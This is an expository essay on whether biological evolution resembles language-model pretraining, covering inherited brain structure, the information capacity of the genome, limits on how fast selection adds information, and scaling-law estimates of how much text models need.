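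In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) report an estimate from ChatGPT that a person would need 2,855 years of non-stop reading to get through GPT-3's training text. That figure fits a speed of 200 words a minute if each of the 300 billion tokens is a whole word. At 0.8 words per token, the same speed gives about 2,300 years for GPT-3 and 250,000 years for DeepSeek-V4, which is close to the age of our species. But whether evolution is comparable to pretraining depends on what our ancestors' experience left in a newborn's brain, and people who compare the two have given three different answers.

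| Version of the analogy | What evolution supplies | What happens during life | Match for a model's training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained brain | Connections that already work | Small adjustments | Ancestors' experience |
| A system built to learn | Layout, learning rules and rewards | Most of the training | One person's experience |
| Life as a prompt | A brain that can learn quickly | Learning like a model's from its prompt | Ancestors' experience |

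### A brain trained before birth

The best evidence for ready-made connections comes from newborn animals. In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had almost no time to learn, so Karpathy concluded that evolution must have some way of encoding a network's weights in DNA. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a similar starting point when nobody knows how to rerun evolution.

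The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. He also described the main difficulty, the "genomic bottleneck". The genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so it can hold only compact rules for growing them. When Patel raised this difficulty, Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights. He said that there must be some dramatic compression, and that some of the learning happens during life, through inherited algorithms. This is a large concession, because the more connections form during life, the less evolution resembles pretraining.

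The zebra example is also consistent with a brain that is largely untrained at birth. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that useful behaviour at birth comes mainly from the brainstem and hypothalamus. He thinks these regions are part of the less than 10% of the human brain that works without prior learning. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the human cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Evidence from infants is hard to interpret because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, and some learning may begin in the womb.

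Experiments on adults show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but they don't show where it comes from. Knoche describes a 2018 study in which Dubey and colleagues disguised parts of a simple platform game, such as by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks. With the main clues about objects hidden, players took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Similar changes hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program on a smaller version of the game, because it had never relied on such clues. Knoche concludes that it is unfair to compare people with untrained networks. That seems right, but people aren't born knowing that keys open doors. They may be born expecting objects to persist and things to fall, but the study cannot separate those expectations from what people learn over years of experience.

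Ilya Sutskever thinks the answer depends on the skill. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution may have given people "a small amount of the most useful information possible". He finds the case for this strong for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age has seen little variety.

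Even for vision, there is evidence on the other side. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites an experiment that compared newborn chicks raised in virtual reality with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer learned to solve the same object-recognition tasks as the chicks when trained on the views available to them.

Sutskever argues that evolution probably did not supply a detailed prior for language, mathematics or programming. People learn mathematics and programming well even though neither existed for most of human history, which suggests to him that humans "might just have better machine learning, period". But evolution would have had to produce that better learning method too, so his argument is evidence only against inherited knowledge of these subjects.

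### A system built to learn

Patel, Byrnes and the researcher Adam Marblestone all hold that evolution mainly designed the learner. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares evolution to a search for good loss functions and hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers in a network. On this account, most training of the brain's connections happens during a person's life.

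Byrnes gives the most detailed version. He proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. He means that these parts are at first as useless as a network with random weights. They still inherit rules for changing their connections, rules for producing output, a large-scale wiring plan and settings that shift with age, so they are not blank slates. One of his arguments is that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, movement and language. A single learning method receiving different inputs would explain this. Byrnes says he isn't sure how widely neuroscientists share the hypothesis.

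Marblestone, who once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, emphasizes rewards. He told Patel in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025) that AI researchers have neglected the signals that determine what a network learns. Pretraining uses one simple signal, the prediction error. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many, which switch on in different areas and at different ages.

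Evolution gave animals intermediate rewards for things like food, warmth, play and exploration, as Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Rewarding only survival and reproduction would not have worked, because an animal would be dead or would have failed to mate by the time it learned from those outcomes. The intermediate rewards differ between species. Human infants attend to faces and voices, while young squirrels attend to acorns, although the learning parts of their brains are built in much the same way.

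A small set of inborn signals could teach a lot, because learned concepts can become attached to them. Marblestone uses spiders to illustrate Byrnes's theory of how this happens. A primitive visual system detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body, and the person flinches. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. Eventually the word "spider" alone can set off the reaction, although evolution didn't supply the word or the full concept.

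A computer model from 2012 shows how one such step can lead to the next. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman gave it a simple detector for moments when one object makes another move. The detector picked out hands, because hands often move things. The model could then learn to tell where someone was looking, with the help of a built-in face detector and the assumption that people tend to look at their hands when using them. Knowing where a parent is looking helps a child work out what the parent is talking about.

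This version avoids much of the difficulty with the small genome. Patel points out that a reward function can take one line of computer code, so a thousand of them need little space. Brain anatomy also fits this version. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in *Nature* that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Wiring specific circuits without learning probably requires many distinct cell types, whereas a general learning system can repeat a few. Still, a count of cell types doesn't show what the circuits do, and Marblestone acknowledges that the theory is far from validated in its details.

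People who accept the general picture still disagree about how much the inherited rewards contribute. Sutskever describes a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage. The patient could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks. The case suggests that inherited emotions help people make decisions, though it doesn't show that they speed up learning. Knoche cites game-playing programs that received an extra reward for novelty and beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known set. That result shows that curiosity helps with exploration, but the programs still needed far more practice than a person does. According to Knoche, Byrnes himself attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered form of reinforcement learning and doubts that rewards are a large factor.

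*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that evolution found a special architecture or learning rule. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly follow, but none has clearly beaten the standard training method for artificial networks. The essay also finds little sign of a major innovation in human brains, which look like enlarged primate brains. But the learning system could have evolved long before humans. Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex already has much in common with ours, and compares the human cortex to an eight-layer network built from the same code as a six-layer one. If so, a few genetic changes could have been enough to produce the human cortex.

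### Life as a prompt

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman instead compares evolution with gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's parameters step by step during training. He compares human learning with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

Comparing pretraining to evolution, and learning from a prompt to human learning, resolves some awkward contrasts between models and people. Teaching a model a new skill by further training takes a large dataset and can damage its other skills. People learn from a handful of examples and rarely lose existing skills as a result. Learning from a prompt is similarly quick. Evolution, like pretraining, is slow, uses a lot of resources, and can remove old abilities as it adds new ones.

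Patel calculates that a model has far more storage for each token in its prompt than for each token it was trained on. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for only about 0.07 bits per training token. It keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each prompt token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage, not knowledge, but they help explain why a model can discuss a chapter in its prompt in detail while recalling a book from its training only vaguely.

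Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reached a similar view through a dispute in linguistics. Some researchers claim that language models disprove the theory that children inherit a universal grammar, because the models learn language without one. If training corresponds to evolution, the models' success is not evidence about how a child learns. To test this correspondence, Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest checking whether a trained model learns an unfamiliar human language from little data but struggles with an artificial one that breaks the rules of universal grammar.

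Their version of the analogy is inconsistent. They call the model's architecture its "digital genome" but describe each adjustment of the parameters as a small mutation. Training changes the parameters, not the architecture, so this genome never mutates. Buckman more consistently compares the parameters to DNA, but he himself objects that large models have more parameters than the genome could store.

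He also acknowledges that a model at the start of a prompt knows far more than a newborn, including many languages and a great deal of history, law and chemistry, all of which people learn during life. Training text therefore cannot correspond to evolution alone. Karpathy distinguishes the knowledge that a model gains in pretraining from the internal machinery it develops for learning from a prompt and solving problems. Only the machinery resembles a contribution from evolution.

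Nobody has measured how a model's trillions of tokens divide between building the machinery for learning and teaching knowledge. In the research that the BabyLM organisers cited, the machinery for learning from a prompt appeared after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, less than 0.02% of DeepSeek-V4's total. It presumably improves with further training, so not all the remaining tokens go to knowledge, but most of the text could still teach things no newborn knows.

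Human learning also lasts, whereas a language model doesn't carry what it learns in one conversation into the next. Karpathy thinks sleep moves some of a day's experience into the brain's connections, and that language models have no equivalent. A person also encounters much more language while growing up than the leading models can take in as a prompt.

### Experiments on inherited structure

Several groups have tested whether a network can pass on something useful in compressed form. Shuvaev and colleagues (2024) built a version of Zador's genomic bottleneck, in which a small "genome" network receives labels for two units in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Because the small network has far fewer parameters than the larger one, it has to capture general patterns in the wiring. The researchers compressed image-recognition networks by several orders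 of magnitude, and the networks rebuilt from the compressed wiring could perform almost as well as the originals before any training of their own. On harder problems, the compressed wiring also helped the networks learn new tasks.

This shows that innate skill can fit into a description much smaller than the network. Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, asked whether inherited wiring helps a network learn language from little text, which is closer to the child's situation. They trained a standard model of 124 million weights on about 4 billion tokens of web text. They then deleted the weakest 20% of the weights and reset the others to the same size, keeping only whether each was positive or negative. They trained the result again and repeated the cycle for six generations, until about a quarter of the connections were left.

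A new model started with the final wiring pattern and trained on 100 million different tokens, roughly as many as a child is exposed to by age ten. Kotar and Tuckute compared it with a standard model and with one whose wiring was equally sparse but random. The model with inherited wiring predicted text better than both and also did better on two standard tests. The randomly wired model did worst at predicting text, so sparse wiring alone does not explain the gain. In a larger trial, they pruned a model from 417 million weights to 109 million. After training on only 100 million tokens, it predicted text about as well as a 124-million-weight model trained on all 4 billion.

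That looks like a fortyfold saving in text, but the larger model's ancestors had already trained on the big dataset. The inheritance was also generous. A connection can be absent, positive or negative, and with three quarters of them absent, recording its state takes about 1.06 bits:

124 million connections × 1.06 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 16 megabytes

For a brain with 100 trillion connections, the same scheme would need about 13 terabytes, thousands of times more than the human genome can hold. The method could work in a brain only if the wiring followed patterns that a much shorter set of rules could describe, as in the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues.

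A further limitation is that the ancestors were trained on exactly the task their descendant would face, on the same kind of text. Kotar and Tuckute say they do not claim to imitate evolution. Their result shows that a compressed inheritance would help a child if evolution had trained on language by predicting words, but it gives no evidence that evolution did so.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) avoided this problem by using artificial languages. They generated many small languages from a set of formal rules, then adjusted a network's starting weights until it could learn any language of this kind from a few examples. The network, which had not been trained on any English, then learned aspects of English from ordinary sentences, and its inherited bias gave it a modest advantage. However, it inherited a full set of weights with no bottleneck, so the experiment doesn't show that a genome could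 carry the same bias.

These three studies make it plausible that inherited structure speeds up learning. But they all used gradient descent to create that structure, which evolution doesn't use.

### What selection can teach

In pretraining, every prediction yields a correction that specifies which way to change each parameter. In evolution, by contrast, mutations are random, and the only feedback is how many offspring an animal leaves, which depends on all of its traits together and on luck.

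In a network with N parameters, a small random change typically alters the loss by only about 1/√N as much as a change of the same size in the best direction, and it is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. In Kotar and Tuckute's smaller model, which has 124 million weights, a small change in the best direction therefore alters the loss about 11,000 times as much as a typical random one.

Populations partly make up for this by trying many variants at once. Buckman notes that, under certain assumptions, the average value of a trait moves along the gradient of fitness, so evolution and gradient descent both improve step by step. He adds that calculating the gradient directly is vastly more efficient. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro go too far in claiming that models experience more "generations" than have occurred in the history of life. They put the number of parameter updates in training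 at billions, while bacteria dividing once a day for 2 billion years would have gone through hundreds of billions of generations.

Evolution is closer to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. Knoche describes each lifetime as a single attempt, with reproductive success as its score. A reasoning model also gets one grade per attempt, but training can then reinforce what worked and carry each adjustment into the next step. Evolution cannot do this with what an animal learned, because offspring do not inherit the neural connections their parents formed during life. They inherit genes, which pass on only a tendency to grow brains that can learn such things again.

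Selection could still favour a brain that corrects its own predictions. Marblestone suggests that the cortex may be a very general prediction engine, in which any area learns to predict some of its inputs from others. If so, the closest human match for pretraining is the predicting and correcting that an infant's brain does all day. Evolution would have built the learning machinery and shaped what the infant attends to, but the data would still have to come from the child's own life.

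### Writing, speech and culture

Pretraining text poses a more direct problem for the analogy. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last few centuries. Computer programming is less than a century old. Evolution therefore had little chance to adapt brains to written language and none to adapt them to code. People learn both, so they must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

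Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that the human capacity for language took tens to hundreds of thousands of years to evolve, so children may well inherit some help with grammar. They point out that Dutch speakers often shorten "dat is" ("that is") to "das" but never do so in certain subordinate clauses. Nobody teaches children this restriction, and they argue that ordinary speech contains too little evidence for children to learn it from. In an informal test, Google's Gemini could also tell where the shortening is allowed and where it isn't, so the evidence may be available to a learner with enough text.

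Any such help must be general, since a baby can grow up speaking any language. No child inherits Dutch vocabulary or the facts in Dutch books. Karpathy argues that evolution can build a behaviour into the brain only if the environment stays predictable for long enough, and that when conditions change quickly, animals that learn during their own lives do better.

Most of what people know about such a changing world comes from other people. Patel gives the example of a bean that is poisonous unless the cook follows a ten-step process. The steps aren't encoded in genes, and no individual could safely discover them alone. People found them through trial and error over many generations and taught them to their children. Patel also cites Quintin Pope's argument that humans had roughly their present mental abilities 60,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago, and that in between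 they gradually developed ways to store and pass on knowledge. If that is right, the enormous growth in human knowledge over the past 60,000 years owes little to genetic change.

Human text is a record of this culture. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro similarly describe a model's environment as the collective output of people who already had language and tools for thinking. A model that learns calculus from textbooks is therefore learning what mathematicians took a few centuries to work out. Its training text includes descriptions of evolution, but the text is not a substitute for the experience of the animals that evolved.

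Culture helps explain how a person can learn so much from relatively few words. A short recipe for preparing the bean saves a child from repeating generations of dangerous experiments. But children receive culture through speech, books and demonstrations, which are already included in estimates of what they hear, read and see, so culture doesn't add more data to the human side of the comparison. A model that reads the recipe also gets this knowledge in a few words.

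## How much could evolution have passed on through the genome?

A newborn has heard very little speech, so whatever a child gets from evolution must come mainly through DNA. The size of the genome therefore limits how much of a model's training text evolution could replace.

### The capacity of the genome

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, and picking one letter out of four takes 2 bits. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, or base pairs:

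3.1 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 775 megabytes

People inherit one copy of the genome from each parent, but the two are so alike that the second adds little information. *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is how large it would be as a plain text file with a full byte for each letter. The correct figure is a quarter of that, about 750 megabytes, which strengthens Patel's point that a trained network's parameters would not fit in the genome.

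Selection seems to use only a small part of this capacity. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) estimate that selection preserves at least 7% of the human sequence, meaning that small changes there usually reduce fitness (the expected number of offspring). That is 54 megabytes if the whole genome holds 775. Peck and Waxman use a rounder total of 700 megabytes and get 49, enough for the text of about 80 English books. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) say that less than 15% of the sequence, or 116 megabytes, is under detectable selection. They add that these regions probably hold less than 2 bits per letter, because different sequences can often do the same job. This information has to specify the whole body, including the brain.

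Peck and Waxman warn that counting preserved letters can badly overstate what selection has contributed. In their model, a population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters, and the effect of each letter depends on all the others. After only about 17 beneficial changes, every further single change is harmful, so evolution stops. Selection then preserves all 5 million letters, and counting them would give 10 million bits, although selection changed only about one letter in 300,000 and the rest are still random. Letters in real genomes depend on each other less. Hledík and colleagues say the count could also be too low, because selection could store a lot of information by slightly favouring particular letters at many places where the effect can't be detected. The firm upper limit is the genome's full capacity of 775 megabytes.

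Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters and that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells.

| Store | Size | Relative to the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved share of the genome (7–15%) | 54–116 megabytes | 0.07–0.15 |
| Whole genome | 775 megabytes | 1 |
| 5 trillion parameters, at 1 bit each | 625 gigabytes | 800 |
| 5 trillion parameters, at 16 bits each | 10 terabytes | 13,000 |
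| 100 trillion synapses, at 1 bit each | 12.5 terabytes | 16,000 |

The genome has one bit for every 16,000 synapses. It would have one bit for every 160,000 if the number of synapses were at the top of the range that Cotra (2020) uses in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*.

The genome is also small compared with training text. If a token carries about 4 bits of information, as Knoche assumed, the whole genome could hold as much information as 1.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the genome could hold at most one part in 21,000 of the information in that text, or one part in 300,000 if only the preserved 7% of the genome counts.

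### How fast selection can add information

Selection may not have had time to fill the genome's capacity for information. The geneticist Motoo Kimura first estimated how fast selection adds information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured information by how improbable a result would be without selection. If one animal in 1,000 carries a gene variant that makes no difference to survival, the variant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. If the variant is useful and selection makes its spread certain, selection has added log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits.

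Spreading the variant has a cost, because animals without it have to die or leave fewer offspring. J. B. S. Haldane had shown that the total number of these deaths does not depend on how strong the selection is. Kimura's insight, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) explains, was that this cost is exactly the information gained. A species can therefore gain information only as fast as it can afford the deaths. Kimura put the affordable cost at 0.199 per generation in natural-logarithm units:

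0.199 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.29 bits per generation

From this he estimated that higher animals have gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That total implies an average generation time of about a year and a half, which is reasonable if most of their ancestors were small.

Robert Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by counting offspring, and he restates the argument in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of them survive on average, so selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. With 16 offspring, that is 3 bits. The brain shares this total with the immune system, the skeleton and everything else, and Worden expects its part to be less than 1 bit.

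In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. His model genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is simply the number of good ones. In a random population that number averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. If the less fit half dies before breeding, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations:

0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4√G

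Sex then mixes the survivors' genes. Some children combine the good positions of both parents, which restores the variation, and the next round of selection can gain about as much again. Without sex, good mutations in two individuals can never combine in one descendant, and the population gains only about 1 bit per generation. With sex, it can gain about √G bits per generation, which is 10,000 for a genome of G = 10⁸ bits.

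Worden calls MacKay's assumption absurd, because the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and a protein folds properly only if its parts fit together. His example is a new organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It could evolve in ten steps of 4 bits, each with a 2% advantage. Each step would take about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the whole organ would take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

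But in that example the steps happen one after another, whereas MacKay's result depends on many improvements spreading at once. Worden's picture is better for a new protein that works only when complete, while MacKay's is closer for traits such as height, which thousands of positions in the genome influence slightly. Hledík and colleagues note that genetic surveys have found this pattern to be common. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 forum post, argued for a limit like Worden's, but its author later added that a simple simulation of a sexual population had failed to match it.

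Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that covers both cases. They define information by how much selection changes the likely outcome of evolution. If evolution ran again under the same conditions, the letters that selection had fixed would come out the same, while the others would differ. Their bound is:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 2 when selection acts on both parents. The bound is up to N times higher than the early limits, but evolution can approach it only when selection on each position is weak. If selection is so strong that every animal without a variant fails to breed, the variant takes over in one generation, but the population gains only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection changes the odds slightly at many positions and leaves most of the change to chance, and it can gain up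 to N bits per unit of C.

Selection must also keep harmful mutations from erasing what it has gained. Early theory suggested that these mutations limit a genome to roughly 1/μ useful positions, where μ is the chance of a mutation at each position per generation. Recombination relaxes this limit as well. Hledík and colleagues found that genome size is probably a tighter constraint for typical populations.

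### The generations since the split from chimpanzees

Roughly 250,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. For the bound of Hledík and colleagues, the table uses the values in their own illustration, an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

| Estimate | Bits per generation | Total over 250,000 generations |
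|---|---|---|
| Kimura's rate | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| MacKay's rate without sex | 1 | 31 kilobytes |
| Worden's limit, with 16 children per couple | 3 | 94 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' illustration | 600 | 19 megabytes |
| MacKay's √G, for the whole genome | 79,000 | More than the genome can hold |

At the rate in the bottom row, selection could have rewritten the entire genome in about 79,000 generations, so that row cannot describe what happened. It only shows that selection had enough time under MacKay's assumptions. Hledík and colleagues doubt even their own illustration, in which selection fills a tenth of the genome in a million generations. Some selection was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and changing conditions would have reversed some earlier gains.

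Even if selection did add 19 megabytes, that is as much information as 38 million tokens of text at 4 bits per token, less than a third of the language that a child encounters by age 12. If selection instead added 1 bit per generation, the total would equal about 60,000 tokens, or half a novel. Either amount has to cover every inherited difference between people and chimpanzees, including those in teeth, feet and immune systems.

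Abilities that we share with other animals had much longer to evolve. Worden estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains first became complex. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to the brain, its inherited design would be 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. He concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, and that the brain's enlargement over the past two million years mostly added more circuits of the same kind. He counts 10,000 generations in that time, which would make each one 200 years long. The true number is nearer 80,000, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. His division of genetic information between the brain and the rest of the body is a guess, and the bound of Hledík and colleagues would allow far more.

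### Can a small genome specify a well-prepared brain?

Small programs can produce very large outputs. A few lines of code can print a billion digits of π, and the bottleneck experiments described earlier rebuilt working networks from much smaller descriptions. Cotra likewise describes evolution as a search through compact genomes that code for large brains.

This is a good answer to the claim that the genome is too small to build a brain, but it doesn't show that the genome could contain the equivalent of a trained model. A genome of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2^(6.2 billion) different brains, while 100 trillion connections that are each either present or absent allow 2^(100 trillion) wirings. The genome can therefore specify only a tiny fraction of those wirings, and these must follow patterns that short rules can describe. An edge detector repeated across the visual system follows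 such a pattern, but the dates of battles and the spellings of irregular verbs mostly do not.

Anyone with a language model's training code, random starting values and dataset could in principle reproduce its parameters. The code may take up only a few megabytes, but the parameters also depend on trillions of tokens of training data. A genome could be just as small if it resembled the training code and childhood experience supplied the data.

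Cotra considered whether researchers could copy the genome's compact design by building a powerful model with only about 750 million adjustable numbers, roughly one for each byte of the genome. She doubted they could do this soon. Each number would have to be used in millions of times more calculation than in an ordinary network, and researchers would need to understand how a genome specifies a brain or invent something equally good.

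A newborn starts with more than its genome. An egg cell contains working machinery that reads the DNA, and the womb supplies hormones, nutrients and muffled sounds. These influences matter, but they don't add a large store of ancestral knowledge. The mother's genes specify most of the egg's machinery, so it is already counted in the genome's capacity. Sounds heard in the womb are part of the child's own experience. Chance events during growth add much detail to the brain's wiring, but this detail is random and contains no knowledge about the world. Hledík and colleagues show formally that selection cannot put more information into an organism's traits than it has put into the genes behind them. Their result doesn't cover information passed on by other routes, such as teaching, but children receive that after birth.

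The best argument that evolution matters is that a few bits can make a large difference. Choosing one of 1,000 possible values for a setting takes 10 bits. In the cellular-automata experiments, adjusting one such setting helped a model more than the artificial patterns did. At 1 bit per generation, evolution could have chosen 25,000 such settings since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees. A change to how long brain cells divide, or to how strongly a child attends to voices, might take very little information and still affect everything the child later learns. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same length, so genome size alone doesn't determine what a brain can learn.

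Worden underestimates this possibility when he rejects a theory of language by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues. They propose that a single event within the past 200,000 years gave people the mental operation that combines words into phrases and phrases into larger ones. Worden calculates that, in a population of about 10,000, the chance of one person acquiring 24 suitable bits at once is about 1 in 2,000. He then dismisses the theory, even though this chance is far above the one in a billion he sets as the threshold for dismissing an event. Each of thousands of generations would also have had the same chance. His calculation therefore doesn't rule the theory out, though it doesn't make it likely either, since nobody knows how many bits the operation needs.

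### A vast search with a short result

Evolution did have a great deal of experience to draw on, which is the strongest intuition behind comparing it with pretraining. If each ancestor since the split from chimpanzees took in the 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits that Knoche estimates for a 12-year-old's eyes, a single line of descent received about 6 × 10²⁰ bits through vision, millions of times the information in DeepSeek-V4's training text. Under the estimates above that are at all realistic, selection kept between 9 kilobytes and 19 megabytes in the genome. Even the larger amount is one bit for every 4 trillion received through vision.

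Cotra tried to measure the scale of the whole search in 2020, as one of several guides to how much computing power it might take to create AI that transforms the economy. She put the first nervous systems at about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For most of that time, she assumed, the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she credited with 10,000 FLOP a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at once:

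10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP a second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 200 trillion times the compute of Grok 4. Nearly all of it took place in very simple animals. If 10,000 human ancestors were alive at any given time since the split from chimpanzees, and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (Cotra's central figure for people today), together they performed about 2 × 10³³ FLOP, or one part in 50 million of the total.

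The total is very uncertain. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that it covers only nerve cells, when rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. Simulating a world like that of the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP a second, which is negligible beside the 10²⁵ for the animals. Simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere could take far more than simulating the animals. Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed such criticisms in 2023 and instead lowered the estimate, to at most 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra gave this approach a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

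Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). In the essay's imaginary dialogue, someone adds up the computation in all brains before modern humans, gets about 10⁴³ operations, and concludes that human-level AI must be far away. Yudkowsky replies that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI would arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. That comparison doesn't help because brains and computers use energy so differently, and he argues that evolution and engineers use computation just as differently. He adds that how much computation engineers need depends on how much they already understand.

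That is a strong objection to using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a forecast. The number is still usable as a rough measure of how much nervous activity took place, but it doesn't measure how much people inherited. Dividing it by Kimura's 10⁸ bits gives 10³³ FLOP for every bit that selection added. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 × 10¹² FLOP for every bit of storage in its parameters. Evolution used so much more per bit because little of a lifetime's nervous activity affects selection beyond its effect on the number of offspring.

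A developer's search for good settings works in much the same way. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models, each with a different learning rate, on a trillion tokens apiece and keeps only the best learning rate. The search processes a quadrillion tokens, but its result is one choice out of 1,000, or about 10 bits. A new model that starts with that learning rate may learn faster, but the learning rate contains none of the text from those runs, so the model still has to be trained on text. A developer who could derive the right learning rate from theory would not need to repeat the search.

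## Does human learning show that models could need far less text?

People become competent with very little text, and the genome is too small to make up for the missing data. The AI researcher Albert Gu, in *More learning, less data*, infers that there must be a learning algorithm, training goal or architecture that needs far less data than today's models do. But a child also has a very large brain and years of experience outside language. Whether a model could learn from so little text depends on how much each of these contributes.

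### Brain size

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is much larger than current models. But Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that even an infinite number of parameters would cut the text a model needs by only a factor of about ten. The essay doesn't show the calculation, though the figure follows from the Chinchilla formula in a few steps.

Suppose a developer has found the best split of a compute budget between N parameters and D tokens. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss almost unchanged. The change lowers the parameter penalty, A/N^α, by about α% and raises the text penalty, B/D^β, by about β%. For the two effects to cancel:

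α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter penalty is therefore β/α times the text penalty, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. With unlimited parameters, the parameter penalty disappears. The developer can then cut the text to a smaller amount, D′, at which the text penalty alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

A and B cancel out, so the saving is the same at every scale. The original constants (α = 0.34, β = 0.28) give a factor of 8.5, and the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues (0.3478 and 0.3658) give 7.1. Both support Patel's round figure. The table uses the corrected constants to show what a finite increase in size would save.

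| Parameters, relative to a balanced model | Text needed for the same loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1/3.5 | 2.9 times |
| 20 times | 1/4.1 | 4.8 times |
| 100 times | 1/5.3 | 19 times |
| 1,000 times | 1/6.3 | 160 times |
| Unlimited | 1/7.1 | Unlimited |

By Patel's figures, the brain is 20 times the size of a frontier model. That difference would explain why a person could learn from a quarter as much data, but DeepSeek-V4 trained on about 260,000 times as much language as a 12-year-old has encountered.

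The limit of about tenfold applies only to models with a compute-optimal balance of parameters and text. An overtrained model, which has seen more text than is compute-optimal for its size, has more to gain from extra parameters. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. On the corrected formula, a model of unlimited size could match its loss with about 90 billion tokens, or 1/170 of the text. That is still as much language as 700 children together encounter by age 12.

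### Does the formula apply to a brain?

The Chinchilla experiments provide little evidence about networks with far more parameters than training tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70% above those of models with similar compute. A 12-year-old has far less data relative to network size, having encountered about one token of language for every 800,000 synapses.

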